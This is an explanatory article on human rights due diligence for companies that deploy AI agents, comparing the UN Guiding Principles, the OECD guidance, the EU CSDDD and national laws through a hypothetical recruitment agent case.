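# Human rights due diligence for companies that deploy AI agents

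## The UN Guiding Principles and the companies behind an AI agent

Human rights due diligence is a company's ongoing process of identifying the harm it does to people's rights, preventing that harm, tracking whether the prevention works and reporting on it. The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Much of the early practice concerned factories, mines and farms, but it now extends to software because companies increasingly use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a refund.

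AI agents make human rights due diligence harder. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payments. An independent UN scientific panel has warned about systems that can plan, use tools and act with limited supervision, according to Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission's *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that several companies are usually responsible for different parts of one agent. One trains the model, another writes the software that turns the model into an agent, others run the services it calls on, and the company using it writes the instructions. If the agent wrongly turns down a job applicant, each company can blame the others. Due diligence has to count as affected people everyone whose rights the agent may harm, including those who, like the applicant, chose neither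 the agent nor the companies behind it.

### Protect, respect, remedy

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) rest on three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by others, including companies (Principles 1 to 10). Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights (Principles 11 to 24). People who suffer harm need access to remedy, such as an apology, a correction or compensation (Principles 25 to 31).

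The state's duty is one of conduct, so a state is not automatically responsible when a private company abuses someone's rights. But it breaches its obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. If a country already has rules on discrimination and privacy but does not enforce them against a company that uses an AI agent for hiring, it fails under the first pillar, whether or not it has a statute on AI.

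The Guiding Principles restate obligations that states already had under human rights treaties. Those treaties bind only the states that ratify them, so the Principles give states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility". A general clause also rules out reading the text as "creating new international law obligations". John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative on the subject, circulated a draft in November 2010, took public comments and revised it (Backer 2024). Governments then endorsed the result in the Human Rights Council, rather than negotiating and signing it as they would a treaty. The United Nations, in an introduction to the Principles, calls them a "global standard of practice" that is not in itself legally binding.

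So a company can fall short of the UNGPs without breaking any law. The standard has force because customers, investors and legislators have taken it up. In November 2025 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, pointed to recent findings by courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that companies can be accountable for abuses linked to their operations or supply chains. Global Issues' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025) concludes that respect for human rights is no longer optional for business, which goes a little far as a general statement. Binding obligations come from national or EU law, and which laws apply depends on a company's size and location.

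### A recruitment agent and the four companies behind it

A hypothetical staffing firm with 6,000 employees and a turnover of EUR 1.8 billion uses an AI agent to handle job applications. The agent screens 200,000 applications a year and either rejects each one or passes it on. It also orders background checks through an outside tool. One in every 20 people it passes on gets a job.

An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects loses, on average, about a 1-in-20 chance of a job, assuming that person would have done as well as the others who got through. If the agent wrongly rejects 1,000 people in a year, which is half a percent of all applications, about 50 of them lose a job they would otherwise have had, though nobody can tell which 50.

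A language model alone could do none of this, because it only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a working loop. In the staffing firm's case, the loop runs roughly as follows. The harness sends the model an application and the firm's instructions. The model returns text, which may be a request to run a tool, such as a background check on the applicant. The harness checks whether its settings allow that tool, runs it if they do, and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a decision, which the harness carries out by sending the rejection or moving the application forward. The harness therefore holds the permissions, while the model produces the judgement about the applicant under instructions that the staffing firm wrote.

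The staffing firm is the deployer, the company that uses an agent in its own operations or services. The harness provider is a software firm of 300 people that earns 12% of its revenue from the staffing firm. The model developer, which trains and supplies the underlying model, is a large company outside the EU that earns less than 0.01% of its revenue from the staffing firm. The background-check company is a tool supplier, which runs a service the agent can call but builds no part of the agent. The revenue shares will matter for leverage, a company's ability to change another organisation's harmful conduct.

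| Role | Company in the case | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Staffing firm | Its instructions, the applications, the outcomes, complaints, later hires | The task, instructions, permissions, human review, whether to use the agent at all |
| Harness provider | 300-person software firm | Logs of each step and tool call, often across many clients | Default permissions, approval steps, logging, which model versions it supports |
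| Model developer | Large non-EU company | Training data, test results, and the text passing through its servers as far as contracts allow | The model's behaviour, its release and retirement, the terms of use |
| Tool supplier | Background-check company | The order, its own records, how good the match is | Data quality, matching rules, the way people dispute a record |

The table assumes that the harness provider hosts the software. If the staffing firm ran the harness on its own servers, it would hold the logs and the harness provider might see very little. Contracts also affect what each company holds and sees, so any deployer's first practical task is to find out whether its own arrangement matches the table.

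Suppose a job applicant is rejected because a background check returned the criminal conviction of a stranger with the same name. The evidence of the mistake exists, but no single company sees all of it. The background-check company can see that the match is weak, but not that a job depends on it. The harness provider has both the conviction and the rejection in its logs, but in one run among thousands. The model developer sees at most a stretch of text. The staffing firm sees a rejected application that looks like any other, and the applicant sees a polite rejection email.

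### What Principles 11 to 24 expect of each company

Under Principle 11, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm it is involved in. The United Nations expects this of companies everywhere, in addition to compliance with national law. The rights covered by Principle 12 are, at a minimum, those in the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the two covenants of 1966) and in the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work. For the staffing firm, these plainly include rights to work, privacy and freedom from discrimination, but they also include many rights that a data protection form doesn't cover.

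Principle 13 extends the responsibility beyond the company's own conduct. A company may cause an adverse impact (an effect that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a human right), contribute to one, or be directly linked to one through a business relationship, and its next steps depend on which applies. Under Principle 14, the responsibility applies to companies of every size, so the 300-person harness provider has the same responsibility as the staffing firm and the developer. Its means of meeting that responsibility may be simpler because it is smaller, but they should also reflect the severity of its impacts. A small firm whose default settings reject people across dozens of clients cannot use its size to justify minimal measures.

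Under Principle 15, a company should have a policy commitment, a due diligence process and a process for remedy, which later principles explain in more detail. Senior management should approve the policy and publish it, with expectations for staff and business partners (Principle 16). Due diligence should start as early as possible in a new activity or relationship and continue afterwards, because the risks change (Principle 17). Continued due diligence is especially important for agents because a model developer can retire or replace a model version, and the agent may then behave differently even though the staffing firm has changed nothing. An assessment made at the time of purchase may therefore be out of date.

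Starting early is the part companies and governments seem to miss most. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) describes how human rights are usually considered only after a system is running, harm has surfaced and courts have become involved. The B-Tech Project, the UN human rights office's programme for applying the UNGPs to digital technology, has responded with a toolkit for building human rights into every stage of an AI system's life.

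Principles 18 to 21 set out the main steps of due diligence. A company assesses its actual and potential impacts, drawing on experts and consulting the people who may be affected (Principle 18). It assigns responsibility and budget for acting on the findings (Principle 19). It tracks whether the action worked, using indicators and feedback from affected people (Principle 20), and it communicates what it is doing, with formal reports where the risks are severe (Principle 21). Throughout, risk means risk to people, so a legal department's estimate of the fine for a discriminatory hiring tool, though useful, is not part of this process.

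If a company finds that it has caused or contributed to harm, it should provide for remedy or cooperate in providing it (Principle 22). Where a country's laws conflict with human rights, the company should honour those rights as far as it can (Principle 23). If it cannot address every harm at once, it should deal first with the most severe harms, or with those that delay would make irreversible (Principle 24). Severity means how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and how far it can be undone. The commentary to Principle 17 warns companies not to assume that due diligence by itself will automatically and fully clear them of liability.

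### The OECD's six steps beside the UN's process

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published a detailed version of this process for AI, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It applies the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are voluntary for companies, although participating governments have committed to promoting them. The guidance's six steps correspond closely to the UNGPs.

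| OECD step | Matching UN principle | Part of "due diligence" in the UN's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management systems | 16 | No, a separate policy commitment |
| 2. Identify and assess adverse impacts | 17, 18 and 24 | Yes |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate them | 19 | Yes |
| 4. Track implementation and results | 20 | Yes |
| 5. Communicate how the company addresses impacts | 21 | Yes |
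| 6. Provide for or cooperate in remediation | 22 | No, a separate process |

The difference in the right-hand column matters even though Principle 15 calls for all of it anyway. A supplier can say it has "carried out human rights due diligence" in the UN's sense and still have no way for a rejected applicant to complain. In the OECD's sense, a supplier that says this should have one, so a buyer would do well to ask which sense the supplier means.

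The OECD's steps also apply to the environment, bribery, disclosure and consumer interests, as well as human rights and labour. The OECD ranks risks by severity and likelihood together, whereas Principle 24 uses severity and irreversibility. A rare but ruinous error, such as a false criminal record that follows a person from one application to the next, could therefore rank lower on an OECD-style score than under the UNGPs. The OECD tempers this by expecting companies to monitor both unlikely severe risks and likely minor ones, and to be ready to respond to whichever is most significant at the time. It treats the six steps as simultaneous and repeating.

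### Where the labels clash

The OECD sorts companies into three groups by activity. Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, annotation, code, computing power and capital. Group 2 designs, builds, adapts, tests, deploys or operates AI systems. Group 3 uses AI systems in its own operations, products and services, and includes ordinary businesses such as banks and manufacturers.

The model developer and the harness provider belong in Group 2, and the staffing firm in Group 3. The background-check company fits the scheme badly, because Group 1 is for inputs to the development of an AI system, and a finished agent orders background checks while it works. This looks like a gap in a scheme designed around building models, though not a very harmful one. The background-check company has a business relationship with the staffing firm whatever its group, so due diligence still covers it.

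The OECD and the EU use "deploy" differently. For the OECD, deploying a system means making it available for use, which is a Group 2 activity. Under the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a deployer is a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The OECD acknowledges the mismatch in a note and places the Act's deployer nearest to its own Group 3. The staffing firm is thus a deployer under the Act but a user in the OECD's terms, and the harness provider "deploys" in the OECD's sense. A contract clause under which "the deployer shall assess risks to human rights" therefore applies to a different company depending on which definition the contract follows. The recruitment case uses the EU's definition.

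A company can also change groups. According to the OECD, Group 2 "could also include" companies that modify existing models and re-deploy them for their own purposes. If the staffing firm further trained the model on ten years of its own hiring decisions and deployed the result, it would move from Group 3 to Group 2, and any bias in those decisions would be its own contribution to the system.

Agents blur this line because much of their behaviour comes from things other than the model. The staffing firm might leave the model untouched but write twenty pages of instructions, connect a new tool and let the agent send rejections without review. Whether it has then modified the system is an open question, because the OECD's phrase is about models and the OECD calls its groups neither rigid nor exclusive. This matters because the OECD's suggestions for users are fairly light: take stock of where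 the company uses AI, find out who developed and deployed it, and ask those companies about their own due diligence. Its suggestions for Group 2 include reviewing test evidence, checking how the system stands up to attack, and consulting outside experts and the people who may suffer harm. A firm that configures its own agent should probably do the Group 2 work for whatever it configures, and the user's work for the rest.

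### What the UN has said about AI

Two UN reports bear directly on companies in the staffing firm's position, and they approach it from different ends.

In May 2025, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts that promotes the UNGPs, published *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment*. The report concerns states and companies that buy and use AI without developing it, and draws on more than 75 written submissions as well as interviews and consultations. The Working Group held that a company's responsibility covers AI systems that it uses but did not develop. It also found that many businesses were still at an early stage of identifying how their AI systems affect people's rights. It defines "deployment" as making a system operational and available for use in the real world, which is close to the OECD's wording, except that the Working Group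 applies it to the buyer.

One of the Working Group's examples shows how responsibility can be disputed when nobody settles the roles beforehand. Spain's professional football league was fined for allegedly failing to carry out a data protection impact assessment before biometric identification systems were introduced in stadiums. The league disputed the fine, arguing that it was not responsible for processing the biometric data. The Working Group cites this as a business trying to disclaim responsibility for a tool it had put into use. A staffing firm that uses an AI agent could make a similar argument, saying that the harness provider ran the software, the developer trained the model, and the background-check company held the record.

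The Working Group listed job advertising, screening, ranking and first interviews among the uses of AI that can harm privacy, non-discrimination and fair working conditions. It observed that the workers most affected by AI systems often have short-term or zero-hour contracts or work through labour intermediaries, arrangements that make up a good part of a staffing firm's business. As an example of policy, it cited the staffing company Adecco, whose AI principles refer to the UNGPs and aim to keep a human in the loop for decisions on recruitment, promotion and dismissal. The Working Group gives no evidence of how often a human at Adecco overrules the system.

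The Working Group's recommendations to companies follow the UNGPs, with some additions for AI. A company should identify the AI systems it uses, put human rights requirements into its tenders, and set up board-level oversight in high-risk areas such as human resources. It should give affected people understandable information, obtain their prior consent, and run or join a grievance mechanism through which people can complain of harm and seek remedy. Consent is the weakest of these measures in hiring, because applicants have little choice unless they can refuse the agent and have a person read their application instead, without penalty.

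The report is also of limited use for agents because the Working Group concentrated on "narrow AI", systems that engineers train for specific tasks or domains. A CV-ranking program fits that description, but an agent built on a general-purpose model, which can order a background check because the model's output called for one, does not fit it well. The same responsibility applies to agents, but the Working Group's examples offer little guidance on permissions, chains of tool calls or a harness provider between the buyer and the developer. The Working Group's report addresses buyers of AI. The UN human rights office presented a separate report at the same Council session on companies that design, develop and implement AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*.

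The Working Group considered some uses of AI incompatible with human rights, including real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. Türk renewed the call for international red lines before the Human Rights Council in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. The Working Group did not list recruitment, but it added that some automated decisions are undesirable even with human oversight, so a staffing firm cannot treat recruitment's absence from the list as permission.

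The human rights office's report of 18 June 2026 names AI agents, but it addresses states. *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, García Salamanca's commentary from the University of Valladolid, sets out the argument. Due diligence is an old standard for states in international law, best developed in environmental cases and newly applied to AI. Four features of AI make it difficult to apply: opacity, which the office sees as worse where several agents interact; scale, because even a small error rate quickly produces errors across a whole population; dependence on large amounts of data; and value chains that run through many companies and countries, so that no single state oversees the whole. The office concludes that these features raise the standard of care. The obligation arises when harm is foreseeable, and since researchers have documented biased and erroneous automated decisions for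 years, a state cannot plausibly claim to be surprised.

The effect on companies is indirect but considerable. The office wants states to regulate private actors along the whole AI value chain, and CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers among them. That list fits the recruitment case better than the OECD's groups do, since a background-check company closely resembles a data broker. The office also recommends impact assessments, independent audits, monitoring in real use, and supervisory authorities that can investigate and order audits of high-risk systems. It says states should refrain from or prohibit uses whose risks cannot be reduced effectively, and it singles out policing, migration, welfare and the military, but not private hiring.

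García Salamanca notes that the office proposes no binding mechanism for states that lack the will or capacity to do any of this, and ends by inviting them to use its advisory services. The 2026 report will therefore affect a staffing firm only where a legislature or regulator has acted on the same ideas.

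## Which due diligence laws bind the company

Under the UN Guiding Principles, every company should carry out human rights due diligence, but regulators and courts can enforce this only where a law requires it, and those laws exclude most companies. Of these laws, the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) covers the most countries. The EU adopted it in June 2024 and narrowed it in February 2026, before any company had to comply. A directive binds member states, so companies will have to follow the national laws that implement it. The amended text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), requires states to adopt those laws by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029.

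The staffing firm in the recruitment case therefore has time to prepare for the CSDDD, though French, German or Norwegian law may already bind it. To see what the CSDDD will require of it, the firm can check its size, then its chain of activities, the rights the directive protects, the duties and finally the enforcement. Size comes first because a company that is too small has no duties of its own under the directive. The directive's articles never mention artificial intelligence, so any requirements for AI agents must come from their general wording.

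### Size and turnover

The directive covers an EU company that has more than 5,000 employees on average and a net worldwide turnover of more than EUR 1.5 billion in two consecutive financial years (Article 2). It also covers the parent of a group that passes both thresholds, and some franchisors with a lower turnover. A company from outside the EU is covered if its turnover within the EU exceeds EUR 1.5 billion. It faces no headcount test because, according to the preamble to the 2024 text, the EU's legal notion of an employee does not transfer easily to other countries.

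The staffing firm exceeds the CSDDD thresholds by 1,000 employees and EUR 300 million in turnover, assuming that it is an EU company and that the 6,000 employees are its own recruiters, managers and office staff. The 2024 preamble counts temporary agency workers as employees of the company where they work, but doesn't settle whether the agency that employs them counts them too. If 1,500 of the 6,000 were temps placed with clients, and a supervisory authority left them out, the firm would have 4,500 employees and no duties under the CSDDD.

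The harness provider, with 300 people, is far below the threshold, and it was also far below the 2024 text's threshold of 1,000 employees and EUR 450 million in turnover. The model developer may well be covered. If it earns EUR 20 billion worldwide, it is covered once a little over 7.5% of that comes from the EU.

### The chain of activities

Companies must look for harm in their own operations, in their subsidiaries, and in the operations of business partners within their chain of activities. When the agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the harm arises in the staffing firm's own operations, because screening applicants is part of its business. The firm must therefore look for this harm even if the software it bought lies outside its chain of activities. The chain matters for harms inside suppliers' businesses, such as the treatment of people who label training data or the way the background-check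 company obtains criminal records.

A bought-in agent probably counts as an upstream service for the staffing firm. Article 3 covers what upstream partners do towards making the company's goods or delivering its services, and the agent does part of the recruiting that the firm sells. Although the article's examples are mostly physical (extraction, manufacture, transport, storage) and it mentions supplying raw materials and products rather than services, the examples follow the word "including" and end with the development of the service itself. The answer is less clear for a carmaker that uses the same agent to hire its own staff, because the agent is only indirectly connected with making cars. The carmaker would still have to deal with wrongful rejections, as harm in its own operations, but it could argue that the harness provider's working conditions fall outside its due diligence duties.

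The directive requires the staffing firm to seek contractual assurances, where relevant, from direct partners in the chain, meaning those with which it has a commercial agreement. The firm "may" seek them from indirect partners if other measures have failed. The harness provider is a direct partner. The model developer is a direct partner only if the firm has its own contract with it, and many deployers instead reach the model through the harness provider's account.

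Downstream, the definition is much narrower and covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. Suppose the harness provider had 8,000 employees and a turnover of EUR 2 billion, and so fell under the directive. Its customers use its software but do not distribute it, so they would be outside its chain. If it hosted the software as a service, it would have no downstream chain at all, since the 2024 preamble leaves out downstream partners related to a company's services. If it sold the software as a product to install, a reseller acting on its behalf would be in the chain, but the staffing firm would not. The same applies to the model developer, which might in fact be large enough to fall under the directive. Neither company would have to examine what customers do with its product as part of its chain.

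There is a way round this, though no court has tested it because no company is yet under the duty. A default setting that rejects every applicant with a gap in their CV is a design decision that the provider makes in its own operations, and Article 10 lists changes to a company's "design and distribution practices" among the measures it may have to take. On that reading, the provider is responsible for the default wherever it causes harm. But nearly every harm from software can be traced to some design decision, so a broad version of the argument would leave the downstream exclusion covering almost nothing. A workable rule might be to treat only built-in behaviour as part of the provider's own operations, and to exclude instructions and permissions chosen by the customer.

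The gap was deliberate. While the directive was under negotiation, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts* pointed out that the UNGPs and the OECD's guidelines cover the full value chain. A separate appeal published by the Centre, *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*, urged legislators to cover the sale, deployment and use of technology by others. Some member states pushed hard against downstream duties, and legislators chose the narrower term "chain of activities", which the member states' ambassadors had already approved in November 2022, according to Agence Europe. The 2026 amendments did not change the definition. The Commission must consider whether to revise it in a report due by 26 July 2031.

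### The rights in the annex

The directive protects some human rights only under certain conditions. Part I of its annex lists specific rights and prohibitions, followed by treaties: the two covenants of 1966, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The directive covers harm to any right on the first list. It covers harm to a right found only in the treaties if a company is capable of abusing that right, the abuse directly impairs an interest that the treaty protects, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

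Two entries on the first list matter most for the staffing firm. One prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and unlawful attacks on reputation, which fits the case of the applicant wrongly linked to a stranger's criminal conviction. The other prohibits unequal treatment in employment. It protects applicants as well as staff, because it refers to ILO Convention 111, which defines employment to include access to a job. The grounds it names are national extraction, social origin, race, colour, sex, religion and political opinion. It doesn't name age or disability, although a screening agent is more likely to discriminate on these than on many other grounds. A lawyer can argue that the entry includes them, because the words "in particular" leave the list of grounds open-ended. EU employment equality law covers both anyway.

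Several rights that agents threaten appear only in the treaties:

- the right to work, which includes the chance to earn a living by work one freely chooses
- freedom of expression and access to information, relevant where an agent moderates posts or answers questions
- social security, relevant where an agent handles claims
- equal treatment outside employment, for instance in lending or insurance

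An adult's right to health is also missing, except where environmental damage causes the harm. Suppose the agent rejects applicants for a senseless reason unrelated to any protected ground, such as the file format of their CV. Their best claim under the directive is probably based on the right to work, so it depends on the foreseeability test. The staffing firm could hardly argue that wrongful rejections in general are unforeseeable, but it might have a better defence if a replacement model introduced the fault overnight.

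The treaty list leaves out the UN conventions on disability, racial discrimination and discrimination against women. It also leaves out the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a separate right to data protection. The Commission can fill a few of these gaps without new legislation, because Article 3 allows it to add treaty articles that all member states have ratified and that fall within a right already listed. The employment article of the disability convention looks like a candidate.

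### What the firm will have to do

The duties follow the steps that the UNGPs and the OECD describe, and the 2026 amendments loosened several of them.

| Point | 2024 text | Text as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and EUR 450 million | Over 5,000 employees and EUR 1.5 billion |
| Questions to business partners | No limit based on the partner's size | Only if necessary; below 5,000 employees, only if no other reasonable source exists |
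| Last resort with a partner linked to harm | End the relationship if the harm is severe | Suspend it until someone addresses the harm |
| Longest time allowed between monitoring assessments | 12 months | 5 years |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Civil liability | An EU-wide rule | National law decides |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029, all companies together |

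The firm first identifies the general areas of its business where harm is most likely and most severe, using only information reasonably available to it. This generally rules out sending questionnaires to suppliers, according to the preamble to the European Union's amending directive, *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026). Screening should rank near the top, since 200,000 applications a year pass through the agent. The firm then assesses the areas it has identified in depth.

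The firm may question its business partners only at that second stage, and it should not ask the 300-person harness provider for anything it could reasonably get elsewhere. This limit should block fewer useful questions than it seems to. The firm already has its own record of instructions and outcomes, so it has no reason to ask for those. The step-by-step logs exist only on the provider's servers, so a request for them is necessary. The provider may withhold trade secrets, but not information that is essential for identifying harm and that the firm can justify requesting.

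Legislators wrote the limit to spare small suppliers, but it depends only on headcount. A model developer with billions in revenue and fewer than 5,000 employees could therefore get the same protection as the harness provider. A deployer would have to go through the developer's published test results and documentation before sending it questions.

If prevention fails, the firm must, as a last resort, take on no new business with the partner and suspend the existing relationship for the activities involved, where the law governing the contract allows it. For example, if the background-check company keeps matching people to strangers' convictions, the firm could stop ordering its checks and keep the rest of the agent running. The firm need not suspend if doing so would cause manifestly more severe harm, and it faces no penalty merely for continuing the relationship while an improvement plan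 has a reasonable prospect of success. Member states must make suspension possible in contracts under their own law, but a developer's standard terms may well be under another country's law, so the firm should negotiate a contractual right to suspend before it signs.

The five-year monitoring interval is long for software whose underlying model can change several times a year, but the staffing firm must also reassess without undue delay after a significant change, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to think its measures no longer work or new risks have appeared. A new model version, or a new tool that lets the agent act without approval, should count as a significant change. The directive does not define the term, so the firm should list its own triggers in its policy. The firm will not need a separate annual statement under the CSDDD, because at its size it must already report under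 the EU's sustainability reporting rules.

More specific EU legislation takes precedence over the CSDDD where they conflict. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply to companies far below the CSDDD's thresholds. Member states may go further than the CSDDD for particular products, services or situations, but not for due diligence in general or for a whole sector. A national rule on due diligence for AI agents used in recruitment might fit that exception.

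### Supervisors, fines and claims for damages

Each member state will appoint a supervisory authority that can demand information, investigate, order a company to stop, and fine it. The 3% cap on fines comes to EUR 54 million for the staffing firm, compared with a cap of at least EUR 90 million under the 2024 text. The fine depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, what the company did to put things right, and what it gained. Anyone who has reasons based on objective circumstances to believe that a company is breaking the rules can report it to an authority. Rejected applicants will find it hard to meet this test on their own, because all they have is a rejection email. A trade union or charity that collects many such emails has a better chance.

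The 2024 text required every member state to make companies liable for damage caused by certain failures of due diligence. The amending directive deleted that rule, Article 29(1), and national law now decides whether a company is liable. Several protections for claimants survived. If national law holds a company liable, the claimant has a right to full compensation, but not to punitive damages. Claimants have at least five years to sue, the cost of suing must not be prohibitive, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. Disclosure would help in a case about an agent, where companies hold the logs and the applicant has none, but only if national law provides a ground for the claim.

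Rühl (*The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, 2026) argues that member states should create civil liability anyway, because private claims have advantages as a means of enforcement. She also argues that states should ensure that victims can bring these claims in European courts. The amendments also dropped the duty to let unions and campaign groups sue on victims' behalf, although states may still allow it.

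### France, Germany and Norway

France's law of 27 March 2017 was the first of these laws. It requires French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries, to publish and carry out a vigilance plan. The plan must cover serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, and the law does not limit it to rights listed in an annex. Latham & Watkins' *Première décision judiciaire sur le fond en application de la loi* explains that the plan covers the company, its subsidiaries, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which the company has an established commercial relationship. A harness provider with a three-year contract should therefore be covered, but one on a one-month trial might not be. Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to order compliance, and victims can sue for damages under ordinary tort law.

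Duty of vigilance claims against Vigie Groupe (formerly Suez) and TotalEnergies failed because the claimants had not given proper formal notice, and by March 2024 only one claim had got past the procedural stage, according to Morgan Lewis' *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024). The union SUD PTT brought that claim against La Poste, the postal company, in December 2021. According to the first judgment, available from Actu-Environnement, La Poste defended its vigilance plan by pointing to yearly discussions in a committee with staff representatives and to a risk map that it reassessed every year. But in December 2023 the Paris court ordered La Poste to complete the plan.

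On 17 June 2025 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2025) upheld that order, which covered four of the five parts the law requires in a plan, including the risk map. There was no financial penalty. Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French “duty of vigilance”* describes the first ruling as fully confirmed. La Poste (2025) called it a partial confirmation and stressed that the appeal judges had substantially corrected the lower court's interpretation of the duty. Both descriptions can be right, since a court can uphold an order but change the reasons for it.

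The judgment gives a fair idea of what a plan for an AI agent would need. A company must tie its monitoring to the risks it has mapped, and generic performance indicators fall short, according to Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025). The company must also be able to prove that it genuinely consulted on its alert mechanism. A staffing firm's plan would fall short if it had one line on "risks from artificial intelligence" and used the agent's average processing time as the indicator. The firm would do better to list wrongful rejection and false criminal matches as separate risks, rank them, and count how often a human reviewer overturns the agent's decisions.

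Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act has been in force since 2023 and now applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. A company must assess its own operations and its direct suppliers every year, and indirect suppliers once it has concrete indications of a violation. If the staffing firm buys the model through the harness provider, it therefore has no duty to assess the developer until it has such indications. The Act lists more prohibited grounds for unequal treatment than the CSDDD, including age, disability, health and sexual orientation. A federal office, BAFA, enforces the Act and can fine the largest companies up to 2% of turnover (EUR 36 million for the staffing firm). A breach of the Act does not in itself create civil liability. In September 2025 the federal cabinet approved a bill that would abolish the reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations,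 but keep the duties to assess and prevent harm. The governing coalition has also agreed to replace the Act with a law that implements the CSDDD.

Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, covers far smaller companies. It applies to Norwegian companies that meet two of three thresholds: 50 employees, NOK 70 million in revenue (about EUR 6 million) and NOK 35 million in assets. It also applies to foreign companies that sell in Norway and owe tax there. Covered companies must carry out due diligence on fundamental human rights and decent working conditions, in line with the OECD's guidelines, and publish an account of it every year.

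Two features make the Norwegian law unusually relevant to agents. First, it covers harm that a company has caused or contributed to, whether or not the victim belongs to any chain, so it would seem to cover a harness provider whose default settings contributed to a customer's wrongful rejections of applicants. Second, anyone may write to the company and ask how it deals with actual and potential harm, in general or for a particular product or service, and the company normally has three weeks to reply. A rejected applicant could ask what the firm does about errors in its agent without evidence of harm. The Norwegian Consumer Authority can order companies to comply and fine them, but the Act gives victims no separate right to compensation.

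| Company | CSDDD, from July 2029 | France | Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing firm | Yes | If French, with 5,000 employees in France | With 1,000 employees in Germany | If Norwegian, or if it sells and owes tax there |
| Harness provider | No | No | No | On the same condition, at almost any plausible revenue |
| Model developer | If EU turnover exceeds EUR 1.5 billion | Only through a French group company that is large enough | With 1,000 employees in Germany | If it sells and owes tax there |

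The national laws may come to cover fewer companies. The CSDDD generally forbids states to use it to justify lowering existing protection, but since 2026 it has allowed them to adjust older due diligence laws to match it, "in particular their scope". France and Germany could therefore raise their thresholds to the EU level. Outside the EU, the British government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would propose a law on companies' human rights impacts in global supply chains, according to Human Rights Watch's *A New Chapter for Corporate Accountability in the UK* (2026). *The UK plans to strengthen corporate accountability. Is the EU falling behind?* (Andrea A., 2026) contrasts the plan with the EU's retreat. How far the British law would cover a company's own use of software will depend on the bill.

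### The argument over the 2026 narrowing

The EU justifies its changes to the due diligence rules mainly as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The preamble to the amending directive cites a report on European competitiveness that called the rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU argues that the law should concentrate on the largest companies because they have the most influence over their suppliers, the greatest impact and the most money to do due diligence properly. It also argues that the law should stop these companies from passing the paperwork down to small suppliers. On civil liability, the preamble cites subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave to member states what they can do well enough themselves.

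Nele Meyer, director of the European Coalition for Corporate Justice, blamed the weakening of the CSDDD on "foreign political interference and corporate lobbying", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ECCJ publishes preliminary legal analysis of watered down CSDDD*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus* argues that the 2024 text was already a hard-won compromise, and that a common liability rule gave clarity to businesses as well as victims. Some foreign pressure is documented. García Esteban (2026), in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, writes that in its trade deal with the United States, reached at Turnberry, the EU promised to keep the directive from placing undue limits on trade between the two. China, meanwhile, has new rules that limit the data about suppliers that companies need in order to comply. Either could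 affect a deployer whose agent runs on an American or a Chinese model.

For agents, the claim that the largest companies have the greatest impact is doubtful. The harness provider earns 12% of its revenue from the staffing firm, which processes 200,000 applications a year with the provider's software. If its other clients pay a similar rate per application, the software handles about 1.7 million applications a year, and a default that wrongly rejects half a percent of them affects about 8,300 people. A 300-person factory could rarely harm so many people so quickly. That doesn't make the old thresholds better in this respect, since they also left the provider out.

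The paperwork argument is stronger. A small provider with eight large clients gains little from eight overlapping questionnaires, its applicants gain even less, and the limit still allows the questions that matter. But the argument doesn't support removing the liability rule, because that rule bound only companies large enough to be under the directive. Without it, an applicant's chance of compensation may depend on which member state's law applies, even when the same agent makes the same mistake.

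### The Commission's guidelines

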